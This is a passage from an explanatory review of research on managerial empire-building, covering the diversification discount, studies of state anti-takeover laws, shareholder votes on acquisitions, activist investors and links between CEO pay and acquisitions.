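Hund and colleagues tested the idea by replacing each diversified company with the single-industry firm closest to it in sales, then calculating the discount as if that firm were diversified. These stand-ins had a discount of 10.6%, compared with 15.2% for the real diversified companies in the same test. The difference came mainly from very small companies and wasn't statistically significant above $250 million in sales. The researchers also randomly shuffled the single-industry firms' industry codes, and the discount remained. That is hard to explain if the discount measures what a company's divisions would be worth in their own industries.

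When Hund and colleagues instead compared diversified companies with single-industry firms of similar sales and age, they found a small premium, but it became insignificant once they controlled for other characteristics. This comparison has the opposite weakness because its basic form ignores industry. A company that is half retailer and half software firm might be matched with a pure retailer, and would then appear to have a premium because retailers have low value-to-sales ratios. Even when they matched on a company's main industry, the premium was 10.3% for companies with an unrelated division and 4.0% for the rest. They accept that mismatched industries produce some of the premium.

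To decide between the two comparisons, they checked which group of firms had shares that moved more closely with each diversified company's shares from day to day. Firms of similar size and age got about two-thirds of the weight, and firms in the same industries about one-third. With these weights, diversified and single-industry companies had almost the same value.

They add that if conflicts between managers and owners caused the discount, comparing diversified firms with large, old single-industry firms should make it bigger, because the conflicts should be worst in large, old diversified firms. But large single-industry firms can have the same conflicts. If large firms of both kinds are too big, comparing them will not reveal the problem.

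### The two rebuttals disagree

Villalonga keeps the Berger-Ofek measure and changes which companies she compares. Hund and colleagues think the measure itself is wrong, so a better choice of companies shouldn't fix it. When they repeated her method for 1978 to 1997, they found no significant effect, as she had. But when they extended it to 1977–2016, with about 670 diversifying companies, excess value fell by a statistically significant 10.0% or 10.2%, depending on the controls.

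Her original estimates look less reassuring in this light. In one version, based on sales and 109 diversifying companies, matching reduced the discount only from about 14% to about 10%. The discount was no longer statistically significant, but a sample that small can't reliably distinguish 10% from zero. Sample size probably isn't the only reason, because Hund and colleagues' own estimates for her period were much smaller than hers.

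Hund and colleagues again blame the measure, rather than concluding that diversifying destroyed 10% of these companies' value. This is less convincing than their main argument, because a company that was too large for its comparison group before it diversified will still be too large afterwards, and comparing the two years should remove most of that error. In their own example, a company needs twice the sales of its comparison firms to show a discount of 10.7%. So for size alone to explain the fall, the average company would have had to nearly double relative to its comparison firms within two years. A big acquisition can do that, but their sample also includes companies that may only have changed how they reported their divisions. Some companies may have bought businesses that were already cheap, as Graham and colleagues found, and some may really have lost value.

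So size and age probably explain most of the gap between diversified companies and other companies, but the fall that follows diversification still lacks a good explanation.

### What an average could show about motives

Even if researchers agreed that diversification lowered value by 10% on average, they wouldn't know why managers diversified. Managers may have had any of the motives that can lead to a bad expansion, or they may have made a reasonable bet that failed. Erdorf and colleagues describe John Matsusaka's theory that a company can't tell which new businesses suit its abilities until it tries them. Some attempts will fail, and a company may be worth less than its parts while it is still searching.

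An average of zero wouldn't rule out empire-building either. Gains in some companies may cancel losses in others, and Denis noted that substantial shares of diversified companies have positive and negative excess values. Gains can also mask losses within a single company. Suppose a company's first move into a new industry adds 30 to its value and its second subtracts 20. The company is worth 10 more than if it had never diversified, so a perfect comparison with undiversified companies would show a premium. Yet its owners would be 20 richer if the manager had stopped after the first move, and the second is empire-building by the definition used here.

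Evidence about the managers themselves is more useful here. Erdorf and colleagues report that companies whose managers owned more shares were less diversified, as the argument from incentives predicts, but researchers found no reliable link between managers' ownership and the size of the discount. Servaes cited Berger and Ofek's finding that companies generally narrowed their focus only when something forced them to, such as outside pressure or a change in managers' incentives. Managers who enjoy running a large company would behave this way, but so would managers who believe the company is worth more in one piece.

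## From 2003: what managers do when takeovers become harder

Marris's theory predicts that companies will grow faster when takeovers become more expensive. Comparing companies that are hard to take over with easier targets isn't enough to test this, because they differ in other ways. A manager who expects a bad year, for example, has more reason to put up defences. Researchers need something that makes some managers safer from takeovers for reasons unrelated to their own companies.

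In the 1980s, a typical hostile bidder (one that tries to buy a company against its board's wishes) borrowed heavily and planned to repay the loan by selling some of the company's assets. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws. If a bidder acquired more than a certain stake without the board's prior approval, these laws barred it from merging with the company or gaining access to its assets for three to five years, which made the bid much harder to finance.

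Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less reason to fear a takeover. Each law applies to companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. Suppose there are two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Delaware passes its law in 1988. If wages then rise by 5% at the first plant and 4% at the second, the extra percentage point is the estimated effect of the law. A boom in New York can't explain the difference, because it would raise wages at both plants.

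Some companies lobbied for these laws, which could spoil the comparison. But the lobbying for each law usually came from a single company that feared a takeover bid. Greyhound's executives, for instance, all but wrote Arizona's law. Other companies incorporated in Arizona got the same protection without lobbying for it.

### What happened at the plants

Bertrand and Mullainathan had census data on American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, with 224,188 annual observations. They also had some data on head offices. They estimated that the laws had these effects:

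| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly pay | +1.3% |
| Pay in head offices and similar sites | about +4% |
| Yearly chance that the company closes or sells a plant | −2.5 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant is newly built or bought | −1.9 points, from about 6.5% |
| Capital spending at existing plants | no significant change |
| Number of plants, capital, employment and output of the whole company | no significant change |
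| Plant's productivity rank within its industry | −1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital | −0.8 points, from about 21% |

Protected companies got rid of fewer old plants, but they also added fewer new ones. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the companies didn't become larger, but their plants became older on average. Less building and less buying contributed equally to the drop in new plants, so a general decline in takeovers can't fully explain it.

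Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life, a phrase they took from the economist John Hicks. Baumol, Marris and Williamson would have expected managers protected from takeovers to expand instead. Managers who want to avoid trouble close fewer plants, because closing one means layoffs and arguments with unions and with the people who run it. They also open fewer, because opening one means finding a good project, perhaps learning a new business, and upsetting the balance of power inside the company. They may pay workers more to avoid conflict.

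The owners can lose a lot this way without the company changing size. Suppose the company could sell an old plant for 50, but the plant is worth only 30 if the company keeps it. A new plant would cost 100 and be worth 120. A manager who keeps the old plant and doesn't build the new one costs the owners 20 on each, or 40 in total. A researcher who looked only for excessive growth would miss this loss.

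The one exception was employment in head offices and similar sites, which grew by 8% to 11%. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe this as the only active empire-building they found, and Williamson's theory predicts it. But their data on these offices covered only four separate years and didn't record where the offices were, so they couldn't compare offices in the same state. The lower estimate also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

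Some of the other results are less certain than the table suggests. The estimated change in companies' capital was +2.2%, with a margin of error from about −2% to +7%, so a modest expansion is possible. The estimated fall in return on capital shrinks to 0.2 points if the analysis allows large and small plants to have different good and bad years. Companies in the affected states also added unusually many plants in the year before their law passed. This is evidence that openings weren't already declining, but it also casts doubt on the method's assumption that these companies were moving in step with the others.

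Even if the average manager prefers a quiet life, some may be empire-builders. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that studies of acquisitions focus on managers who buy companies, while their own results describe managers in general. A minority of empire-builders would fit the acquisition losses of 1998 to 2001, when fewer than a hundred deals accounted for the whole net loss.

### Where competition is weak

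A manager with strong competitors may not be able to enjoy a quiet life even if no one can take over the company. Giroud and Mueller tested this in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2009), using the same 30 laws and the accounts of 10,960 companies. They measured competition in each industry by adding the squares of the companies' market shares. Two companies of equal size give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while ten give 0.1, so a lower number means more competition.

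After the laws passed, operating profit fell by an average of 0.6% of assets, from about 7.4%. The drop was 1.5% of assets in the least competitive fifth of the sample and 0.1% in the most competitive fifth. When newspapers first reported the laws, share prices fell by 0.67% in the least competitive third of industries and hardly moved in the most competitive third. These price changes are easier to interpret than the share price reaction to an acquisition announcement, because news about a law doesn't reveal much about any one company's business.

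Giroud and Mueller found no increase in capital spending, asset growth or acquisitions, but wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose in uncompetitive industries. They think this fits the quiet life, since managers who dislike conflict won't haggle with suppliers, unions or their own departments. Higher overheads would also fit Williamson's view that managers like having more staff. The results therefore count against the idea that managers expand through investment and acquisitions, but less clearly against the idea that they add head-office staff.

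Giroud and Mueller found that, on average, the laws didn't significantly reduce a company's chance of being taken over. The laws did reduce it in competitive industries, where profits hardly changed, but not in uncompetitive ones, where profits fell. They suggest that protected managers in uncompetitive industries became wasteful, which made their companies more attractive targets and offset the laws' effect. That is possible, but the clearest damage still occurred where there is no direct sign that the laws prevented takeovers.

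### Managers who play it safe

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, studied the same laws and found that managers became busier. Companies covered by a law made 27% more acquisitions than comparable companies. Two-thirds of the extra deals took them into new industries. Their cash holdings rose by 13%, and their share prices became about 5% less volatile. (The laws protect a company from hostile bidders but don't stop it from buying others.)

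Gormley and Matsa argue that these managers wanted to reduce their own risk. If their company fails, they have far more to lose than shareholders who have spread their money across many companies. Suppose a company can pay 100 for a steady business that is worth 90. The shareholders lose 10, but if the purchase keeps the company out of bankruptcy in a bad year, it may save the manager's job.

This is a different motive from wanting a bigger company, but the purchase is still empire-building, since the owners lose by it.

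To tell this motive apart from Jensen's, Gormley and Matsa looked at which companies made the extra acquisitions. They found that the increase came from companies with above-average debt and below-average cash flow, with no increase among the rest. Under Jensen's theory of free cash flow, it should have come from companies with plenty of cash and little debt. The increase was also concentrated in companies whose managers owned more of the shares, and was strongest under chief executives younger than 55, who had more of their careers to protect.

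If they are right, two standard remedies can backfire. Debt makes bankruptcy more likely, and a large shareholding ties more of the manager's wealth to one company, so both give a cautious manager more reason to reduce the company's risk at the owners' expense. But the same remedies seem to help when managers prefer a quiet life. Gormley and Matsa found that after the anti-takeover laws passed, profits tended to fall in companies with little debt or little managerial ownership.

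They say earlier researchers missed the extra acquisitions because of two statistical errors. One was a flawed way of adjusting for conditions in each industry and state. The other was controlling for things that the law might have changed. For example, if protected companies grow by buying others, adjusting for company size removes some of the effect.

The evidence that these deals harmed shareholders is weaker than the evidence that they happened. The evidence of harm is an average announcement return of −1.2%, which is especially hard to interpret because the buyers were often at risk of financial distress and paid with their own shares.

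Masulis, Wang and Xie (2007) reported that companies with more takeover defences made worse acquisitions, which supports the older view that protected managers build empires. But they judged the acquisitions by announcement returns, so the general objections to that measure apply to their result. Companies also mostly choose these defences themselves, and a company that expects a bid has more reason to adopt them. A struggling company might therefore have both strong defences and disappointing deals, even if the defences didn't cause the deals.

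### Did the laws make managers safer?

All the studies of business combination laws assume that the laws protected managers. Many lawyers doubt this, because boards already had a stronger defence called the poison pill. A board with a poison pill can issue new shares or rights to every shareholder except the bidder, which shrinks the bidder's stake and makes the takeover too expensive. A board can usually adopt a pill within a day, so the option to create one protects even companies that don't have one. Delaware's Supreme Court approved poison pills in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law.

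In *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, Catan and Kahan (2014) argue that the laws are therefore a poor measure of the takeover threat managers face. They re-examined three studies of managers' shareholdings, corporate debt and bond prices, and attributed the results to coding errors, missing variables or badly chosen methods. They didn't do the same for the quiet-life results.

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, agree with some of this criticism but think researchers can still use the laws. They point out that 38 states had an earlier, very strict set of takeover laws until the US Supreme Court struck one down in 1982, so many companies were well protected in the early part of the period that researchers had treated as unprotected. Most states with business combination laws also passed other takeover laws,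 and many companies had defences of their own.

They ran simulations to see how much this could matter. In one, only the earlier laws had any effect. The standard method still found a significant effect of business combination laws 52% of the time, using a threshold that should give a false alarm 10% of the time. The average estimate also had the wrong sign.

Karpoff and Wittry then tested seven outcomes in real company accounts, including profit, capital spending, cash and debt. In their first tests, all seven changed significantly after business combination laws took effect. When they allowed for other laws, court decisions and companies that had lobbied for protection, four of the seven effects, including the one on profit, were no longer significant. Among companies that already had their own takeover defences, none of the seven was significant.

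Lobbying was sometimes a serious problem. When the oil company Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy a stake in Boeing in July 1987, Washington's legislature met in a special session and passed a business combination law within two weeks. That law can't sensibly be treated as unrelated to Boeing's circumstances.

Baker (2021), in *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, found another problem with the standard method. States passed their laws in different years, so the method partly compares newly protected companies with already protected ones. Suppose a law lowers profit by 1 point in its first year and by another 2 points in its second. One state passes it in 1988 and another in 1989. In 1989, companies in the second state lose 1 point, while those in the first lose another 2. If the first group serves as the comparison, the law seems to have raised profit by 1 point.

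Baker re-estimated the effects on Karpoff and Wittry's seven outcomes without using already protected companies for comparison. Almost all the estimated effects of business combination laws were close to zero or reflected differences that had begun before the laws passed. Laws that endorsed poison pills may have led to slightly more debt, but most theories predict that protected managers will borrow less.

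Gormley and Matsa say that their results hold up when they leave out companies that lobbied and allow for other laws and court rulings. But these results rely on the same uneven timing of the laws, and one of them conflicts with later figures. In their 2018 article, Baker, Karpoff and Wittry find that companies' cash holdings fell after the laws, or did not change significantly once they account for the legal background. Gormley and Matsa found a clear rise. The two studies use different control variables, which might explain the disagreement, but a finding that changes direction with the choice of controls needs more support.

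### The quiet life after the criticism

Baker's re-analysis weakens the case that the laws lowered profits. But it used company accounts, which don't show when a company opens or closes a plant, so it doesn't directly test Bertrand and Mullainathan's most distinctive results.

Some of the criticisms also apply less to those results. Bertrand and Mullainathan repeated their main tests using only the years from 1987 to 1995, long after the strict early laws had gone, and still found fewer plant openings, fewer closures and lower productivity. Baker's problem with timing matters most when an effect changes over the years, but the estimated fall in openings hardly changed after the first year. The fall in closures did grow, but that would usually make the standard method understate it. The other takeover laws and companies' own defences could still have distorted these results.

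If poison pills had already protected managers from takeovers, it is hard to see why a business combination law would change how they ran their factories. The law may have added some protection after all. Poison pills were legally uncertain outside Delaware, and courts in several other states rejected some of them. Karpoff and Wittry have also argued that using a pill can hurt managers. Baker replies that investors have no reason to punish managers more for blocking a bid with a pill than with a law. Alternatively, something else may have changed in these companies at about the same time.

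The criticism also weakens the case against empire-building. Bertrand and Mullainathan argued that managers became safer and still didn't expand. But if the laws didn't make managers safer, their failure to expand is weak evidence of what they wanted. The quiet life is still a plausible account of many managers, and some unusually detailed evidence supports it, but we can't conclude from the laws that it is more common than empire-building.

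The evidence that competition restrains managers is also weaker, because Giroud and Mueller's main test depends on the same laws. They do cite evidence that doesn't depend on those laws, such as Stephen Nickell's finding that productivity grew faster at British manufacturers with more competition. But they note that this may also be because companies with more rivals have more examples to learn from. Competition still has the practical advantage as a remedy that a board can't vote to block it.

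A board can do that to a hostile takeover. Doubts about the laws don't show that the threat of takeover never worked. The oil companies Jensen studied returned billions to shareholders under such a threat in the mid-1980s, before poison pills were clearly legal. But if a board can now stop almost any bid it dislikes, the threat is weakest where managers and directors are most determined to stay. A bidder's main way around a poison pill is to persuade shareholders to replace the directors, so that a new board can remove the pill.

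## From 2008: disclosure, shareholder votes and activists as checks on expansion

A poison pill can keep out a bidder, but a company's existing shareholders can still object to an expansion. To object in time, they need to know how the expansion is going or have a say before it happens. Since 2008, researchers have found fairly good ways to test whether either helps.

### Letting shareholders see the results

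Until the late 1990s, American multinationals had to report their earnings in each region of the world. A new accounting standard, SFAS 131, then dropped this requirement for most of them. They still had to report foreign sales, so shareholders could see that a foreign business was growing but not whether the growth was profitable.

Suppose a company has 900 invested at home and 100 in Mexico, and earns 12% on both. Its manager invests another 100 in Mexico, but this new investment earns only 4 a year. If the company reports Mexico separately, shareholders see the return there fall from 12% to 8%. If it reports only the total, they see the overall return fall from 12% to 11.3%, which they could easily mistake for an ordinary bad year.

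*Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* (Hope and Thomas, 2008) compares companies that kept reporting regional earnings voluntarily after the new standard with companies that stopped. Those that stopped expanded their foreign sales more, and had lower foreign profit margins and lower market values. The two groups hadn't differed in these ways before the standard, and their domestic businesses didn't diverge afterwards. Because the study uses sales, margins and market values, it avoids the problems with announcement returns.

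The main objection is that companies chose whether to stop reporting their foreign profits. A manager who already planned a doubtful expansion abroad had a good reason to stop, so the bad plan may have caused the lack of reporting rather than resulted from it. Companies might also stop reporting to hide healthy profits from competitors, but that explanation fits poorly with their lower margins. Either way, shareholders should probably worry when a company stops reporting the profits of a business it is expanding.

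### A compulsory vote in Britain

Disclosure helps shareholders only if they can act on it. Until July 2024, companies on London's main market needed their shareholders' approval for an acquisition if the target exceeded 25% of the buyer on any of four measures: assets, profits, the price relative to the buyer's market value, and gross capital (roughly, shares plus debt). For example, a company worth 1,000 with profits of 80 had to hold a vote before paying 200 for a business with profits of 24, because the price was only 20% of the buyer's market value but the target's profits were 30% of the buyer's.

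Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, studied 1,264 acquisitions that British companies announced between 1992 and 2010. Of these, 383 needed a shareholder vote, and shareholders approved every deal that reached a vote.

This could mean that shareholders will approve anything, or that managers don't propose deals they expect shareholders to reject. To find out, Becht and colleagues compared announcement returns, which averaged 2.5% for deals that needed a vote and 0.8% for smaller ones that didn't. In total, shareholders gained $13.6 billion on the deals that needed a vote and lost $3 billion on the others.

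Larger deals may differ from smaller ones in other ways, so it is more useful to compare deals close to the threshold. Among deals of similar relative size, returns averaged 3.0% with a vote and 0.8% without. A stricter test that combined all four measures found a sudden jump in returns at 25%, although missing data left only 249 deals, and the test relied on the 174 within 25 percentage points of the threshold. Deals didn't bunch just below 25%, so managers don't seem to have been shrinking them to escape the vote, which would have been hard to do on four measures at once.

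The number of deals didn't drop just above the threshold either, but the price seems to have changed. For listed targets near the threshold, buyers paid an average of 33% above the previous day's share price if they faced a vote, and 53% if they didn't. A rough calculation suggests this is about enough to explain the difference in returns. If a target's shares are worth 100 before the bid, a buyer facing a vote pays 133 instead of 153 and saves 20. If 153 is a quarter of the buyer's own value, the saving is about 3% of that value. However, most of the targets in the study were unlisted and had no share price to compare with, and the difference in premiums was only marginally significant.

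Failed bids also suggest that the vote restrained prices. In 16 of the 20 withdrawn deals that would have needed a vote, a rival bidder bought the target, and 14 of those rivals didn't have to hold a vote under the same rule. Among withdrawn deals that didn't need a vote, only two targets went to a rival.

Prudential's attempt in 2010 to buy the Asian life-insurance business of the American insurer AIG shows what could happen when managers misjudged their shareholders. Prudential's share price fell 22% relative to the market in two days. A firm that advises large investors on how to vote recommended rejecting the deal, and a hedge fund opposed it publicly. Prudential's chief executive tried to get a lower price, AIG refused, and the deal collapsed without a vote. The share price then recovered almost completely.

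A lower price can turn a bad acquisition into a good one. If a target is worth 100 to the buyer, paying 110 makes its owners poorer by 10, while paying 95 makes them richer by 5. The company grows by the same amount either way, but only the first purchase is empire-building. The owners gain at the expense of the target's sellers, so Becht and colleagues don't claim that the vote benefits society as a whole.

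Their case depends heavily on announcement returns, which also reflect whatever investors learn about the buyer. Comparing deals on either side of the 25% threshold removes much of this problem, because buyers just above it should have no more bad news to reveal than buyers just below it. But buyers that needed a vote also had to send their shareholders a detailed argument for the deal, and their announcements contained more information. Some of the higher return may therefore be a response to better disclosure or more persuasive advertising. The evidence on premiums doesn't have this weakness, but it covers far fewer deals.

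Britain's financial regulator stopped requiring shareholder votes on most large acquisitions in 2024, hoping to attract more companies to London. The change should eventually allow a new test of whether the votes kept prices down. If they did, British buyers should now be paying higher premiums for targets that would once have required a vote.

### Avoiding the vote in America

In 2010 the American food company Kraft bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury. Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, thought the price was too high. Kraft had planned to issue enough new shares to require a shareholder vote, but after Buffett objected, it changed how it would pay, and no vote took place.

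American stock exchanges require a shareholder vote when a buyer issues new shares equal to 20% or more of those it already has, whatever the size of the deal. A company making an acquisition worth 25% of its own value needs a vote if it pays entirely in shares, but not if it pays 6% of its value in cash and issues shares for the remaining 19%.

Li, Liu and Wu (2018), in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*, looked for signs that managers deliberately avoid shareholder votes, using 5,223 American deals from 1995 to 2015 in which the buyer paid at least partly in shares. Among deals paid for with both cash and shares, an unusual number involved issuing new shares equal to just under 20% of the buyer's existing shares, the level at which a vote is required. There was no such cluster among deals paid for only in shares, where buyers couldn't adjust the mix.

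They then compared all-share deals that needed a shareholder vote with part-cash deals that would have needed one if the buyer had paid entirely in shares. Buyers that avoided a vote had announcement returns at least 3 percentage points lower and paid premiums at least 12% higher. These buyers were also more likely to have plenty of cash flow without especially good growth prospects, the combination that worried Jensen. Large professional investors such as pension funds tended to own less of them.

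Some buyers seem to have prepared to avoid a vote. In the year before the deal, companies that avoided one had issued more shares, paid out less to shareholders and built up more cash than similar companies. They could have been saving for an ordinary purchase, so this doesn't prove that they planned to avoid shareholders. But cutting payouts can help a manager escape two checks at once, because the retained cash pays for the deal and removes the need for a vote.

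Buyers can also have innocent reasons to avoid a vote. Votes take time, and a target's value can change while the buyer waits. Li and colleagues found that avoidance was more common among the largest deals, where delay may be riskier. But the risk of delay alone wouldn't easily explain why these buyers pay more and get a worse reaction from investors.

The comparison mixes the effect of avoiding a vote with the effects of other differences between the two groups, including the form of payment. A second test therefore covered only all-share deals and compared those just above 20% with those just below. Announcement returns were 4.3 percentage points higher where shareholders had a vote. The benefit was concentrated in companies with large professional shareholders, who have the staff to study a deal and enough votes to affect the outcome. Li and colleagues also report better operating performance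 after the mergers that required a vote, a result that doesn't depend on the first few days of trading.

This test has its own potential flaw. A manager with a bad deal just above the 20% threshold could add some cash and drop out of the all-share group, leaving better deals behind. If many had done so, there should be a gap in the number of all-share deals just above the threshold. There wasn't one, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result, though a few bad deals leaving the group could still inflate it.

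The British and American studies have different weaknesses but reach similar conclusions, and together they are reasonable evidence that a compulsory vote restrains buyers, especially from overpaying. The American evidence also shows why it matters what triggers the vote. American managers could often avoid one by choosing a different form of payment, whereas the British rule applied however the buyer paid. Li and colleagues recommend extending the American requirement to all large deals.

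### Spending limits and audits

Companies use thresholds internally too. A division manager can often spend freely up to a limit but must justify anything above it to headquarters. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, explain this as a response to a manager who always wants more capital and knows more than headquarters about what the division's projects are worth. Headquarters can find out what a project is worth by auditing the request, but audits are expensive.

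An example with invented numbers shows how the limit and the audit work together. A division should spend 100 if its projects are good and 60 if they are ordinary. The two cases are equally likely, and only the manager knows which one is true. Spending 10 too much or too little costs the owners 1, and being off by 20 costs them 4.

If headquarters only asks, the manager will always request 100. Headquarters could set a limit of 60 and audit every larger request, cutting the division back to 60 if its projects are ordinary. A manager with ordinary projects then gains nothing by asking for more. The division always spends the right amount, but headquarters has to pay for an audit half the time.

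Headquarters can audit less often if it raises the spending limit. Suppose any division can spend 70 without questions. Headquarters audits two-thirds of larger requests, granting exactly what the division's projects justify, and grants 90 to the rest. A manager with ordinary projects, which justify 60, who asks for more than the limit has a two-thirds chance of getting 60 and a one-third chance of getting 90. That averages 70, so again the manager gains nothing by asking.

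Headquarters could also give every division 80 and never audit. The cheapest arrangement depends on the price of an audit:

| Policy | Owners' expected cost if an audit costs 3 | If it costs 6 | If it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 60, audit every larger request | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Limit of 70, audit two-thirds of larger requests | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 80 for everyone, no audits | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

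So headquarters should audit only requests above the limit, and usually only some of them. Under the middle policy, a division with ordinary projects spends 70 when it should spend 60, while one with good projects sometimes gets 90 when it should get 100. Harris and Raviv likewise conclude that companies can over-invest where capital is least productive and under-invest where it is most productive, even though headquarters does the best it can.

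In a later paper, *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998), Harris and Raviv find that headquarters should leave more decisions to lower managers when investigating projects is more expensive, as in the last column. The cost of checking might explain why headquarters in Hoang and colleagues' survey let so much capital spending go ahead without explicit approval.

Like the British vote, audits work mainly as a threat. In the example, managers ask for more only when they have good projects, so every audit confirms that the request was honest. The policy works only if managers believe that headquarters will keep auditing. But after a few years of audits that never catch anyone, headquarters will be tempted to stop paying for them, and managers with ordinary projects will start asking for 90.

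Headquarters can also discourage spending requests without auditing them. *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* models a manager who enjoys every extra dollar of investment and a headquarters that can respond to high spending today by being stricter later. This gives the manager a reason to save requests for projects that deserve them. It is cheaper than an audit, but it can punish a manager who finds several good projects in a row.

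Real audits are also less reliable than the ones in the example, because auditors get much of their information from the division they audit. Audits don't restrain a chief executive who wants a larger company, and neither does the divisional structure that Williamson admired.

### Activist investors

Shareholders who want to restrain a chief executive may need someone to organise them. Activist hedge funds typically buy a minority stake in a company and press for changes, such as a new chief executive, new directors or the sale of a division. They don't need to buy the whole company, so a takeover defence is less of an obstacle.

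Gantchev, Sevilir and Shivdasani's *Activism and Empire Building* (2019) studied campaigns by 242 activist funds at American companies between 1995 and 2011. Companies that had recently paid for a large acquisition with their own shares, or made one that investors disliked, were twice as likely to attract an activist. Companies that had sold businesses were about a third less likely to attract one.

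To see what activists changed, they compared these companies with others in the same industry and year that had similar market values and Tobin's q. All had made at least one acquisition in the previous five years. Over the three years after a campaign began, the activists' targets were about a third less likely to make an acquisition and about 28% more likely to sell a business. Their acquisitions were less often large or in unrelated industries, and had announcement returns 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points higher.

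Acquisitions fell whether companies paid in cash or in shares, so Gantchev and colleagues infer that activists don't reduce them mainly by taking money out of the company, as debt does. A large or badly received acquisition paid for in shares raised the probability of the chief executive's dismissal by almost five times at activists' targets relative to other companies. Companies cut back further on acquisitions where activists placed new directors on the board or where the chief executive's pay became more sensitive to performance.

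It is hard to tell whether activists caused these changes or chose companies that were about to change anyway. A company that has just made three large acquisitions will probably make fewer over the next three years, if only because its managers are busy combining the businesses. Requiring the comparison companies to have made one acquisition doesn't fully solve this problem. Gantchev and colleagues also compared companies where a fund was campaigning with companies where the same fund held shares passively, and looked at funds that switched from passive to active. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the funds were just good at picking companies. But a fund may become active when it sees that managers are ready to give way.

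The study's firmest findings are the fall in acquisitions and the rise in sales of businesses, because neither depends on announcement returns. The claim that the remaining acquisitions were better rests on those returns, and investors might welcome a deal because an activist is watching the managers, whatever they think of the target. Without that claim, it is harder to know how many of the abandoned acquisitions would have been good ones.

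The study also leaves out companies that another buyer acquired within three years of the campaign, because a company that no longer exists can't make acquisitions. But this removes many of the activists' biggest successes. Boyson, Gantchev and Shivdasani (2017) found in *Activism mergers* that activists create value mainly by influencing takeovers of the companies they target, and that their campaigns substantially raise the chance of an offer. Some of the gains from activism therefore still depend on a working takeover market. A campaign that ends in a takeover removes one set of managers, but it can also make their company part of a larger one.

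## 2025: what happens when executives are paid for growth

Votes and activists restrain managers who already want to expand. Owners can also try to change what managers gain from expanding, starting with their pay.

Chief executives of large companies usually earn more than those of small ones. That may be reasonable, since a large company may need a more able manager. It becomes a problem if managers can raise their own pay by making the company bigger.

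Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, compared chief executives whose companies' shares had performed equally well. Those who had expanded most over the previous three years, measured by growth in the number of shares, earned a third more than those who had expanded least. Pay rose after companies grew but didn't fall after they shrank. Good share returns were followed by higher pay only to the extent that the company had kept the money instead of paying it out as dividends. If keeping the money leads to higher pay, a manager who pays out spare cash, as Jensen recommended, gives up future pay as well as control. But able managers may both expand companies and earn raises, so these patterns don't prove that growth itself caused the higher pay.

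### Pay after acquisitions

In *CEO compensation and bank mergers*, Bliss and Rosen (2001) studied bank mergers between 1986 and 1995. The mergers generally didn't improve the banks' relative performance or benefit the buyers' shareholders, but they raised chief executives' pay, mainly by making the banks bigger.

Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, examined chief executives' total wealth, including their shares and options. In three-quarters of the mergers that left the buyer's shareholders worse off, the buyer's chief executive still ended up wealthier. According to a university summary, *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007), the study covered 370 mergers from 1993 to 2000, and the losing buyers' shares lagged the market by about 52%.

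New grants of shares and options made up for the losses. Suppose a chief executive owns $10 million of shares and loses $2 million when they fall by 20% after a bad merger. If the board then grants $3 million more in shares and options than it would have without the merger, the chief executive is $1 million richer. Harford and Li found that poor performance reduced pay more at buyers with stronger boards. They found no similar reward when companies spent heavily on capital projects instead of acquisitions, so a manager who cared only about pay would prefer acquisitions.

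The link between acquisitions and pay may have since disappeared. In a 2021 draft, *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, Leonce Bargeron and David Denis examined acquisitions worth at least 5% of the buyer. From 1993 to 2005, chief executives' pay grew about 8 percentage points more in years with such an acquisition than in other years. From 2006 to 2018, there was almost no difference. The extra pay had mostly followed deals paid for entirely with the buyer's shares, and these deals fell from 23% of acquisitions to 6%.

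Bargeron and Denis offer a more innocent explanation for the extra pay. A target's owners may worry that the buyer is paying with overpriced shares. The offer looks more trustworthy if the buyer's chief executive agrees to take more pay in those shares, but the chief executive will want higher total pay in return for the risk. This only helps if the target's owners hear about the new pay before they accept. In the published version (2026), Bargeron and Denis report little support for the view that managers' self-interest explains the raises.

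### Paying managers in shares

In 1990 Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. At that rate, a chief executive whose project loses shareholders $20 million loses $65,000, which even a modest raise would cover. The familiar remedy is to give managers more shares, so that they lose more money on such projects.

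In *The Impact of Mergers and Acquisitions on Executive Pay*, Guest found that chief executives in Britain got similar raises after good and bad acquisitions. But bad acquisitions didn't make them richer, because the shares they owned lost value.

Shares and options can have different effects. Suppose a company's shares trade at 100, and a deal is equally likely to move them to 130 or 60. Shareholders lose 5 per share on average. A manager with an option to buy at 100 gains 30 if the deal succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, an average gain of 15. *How CEO Compensation Affects M&A*, in strategy+business, describes a 2012 study by David Becher, Jennifer Juergens and Jack Vogel that fits this pattern. Chief executives who received large blocks of shares made fewer but better acquisitions, while options led to more acquisitions but not better ones.

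Bargeron and Denis cite two other studies with conflicting results. In one, buyers that relied heavily on share-based pay paid lower premiums. In another, chief executives with more valuable shares and options made more acquisitions and paid higher premiums. Managers can also undo the effect of share-based pay by selling their shares. In *Do They Walk the Talk?*, Devers, McNamara and colleagues found that chief executives tended to exercise options and sell shares after announcing an acquisition, especially if the share price had done well. Share grants would therefore work better if managers had to hold the shares for several years.

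### Bonuses for revenue

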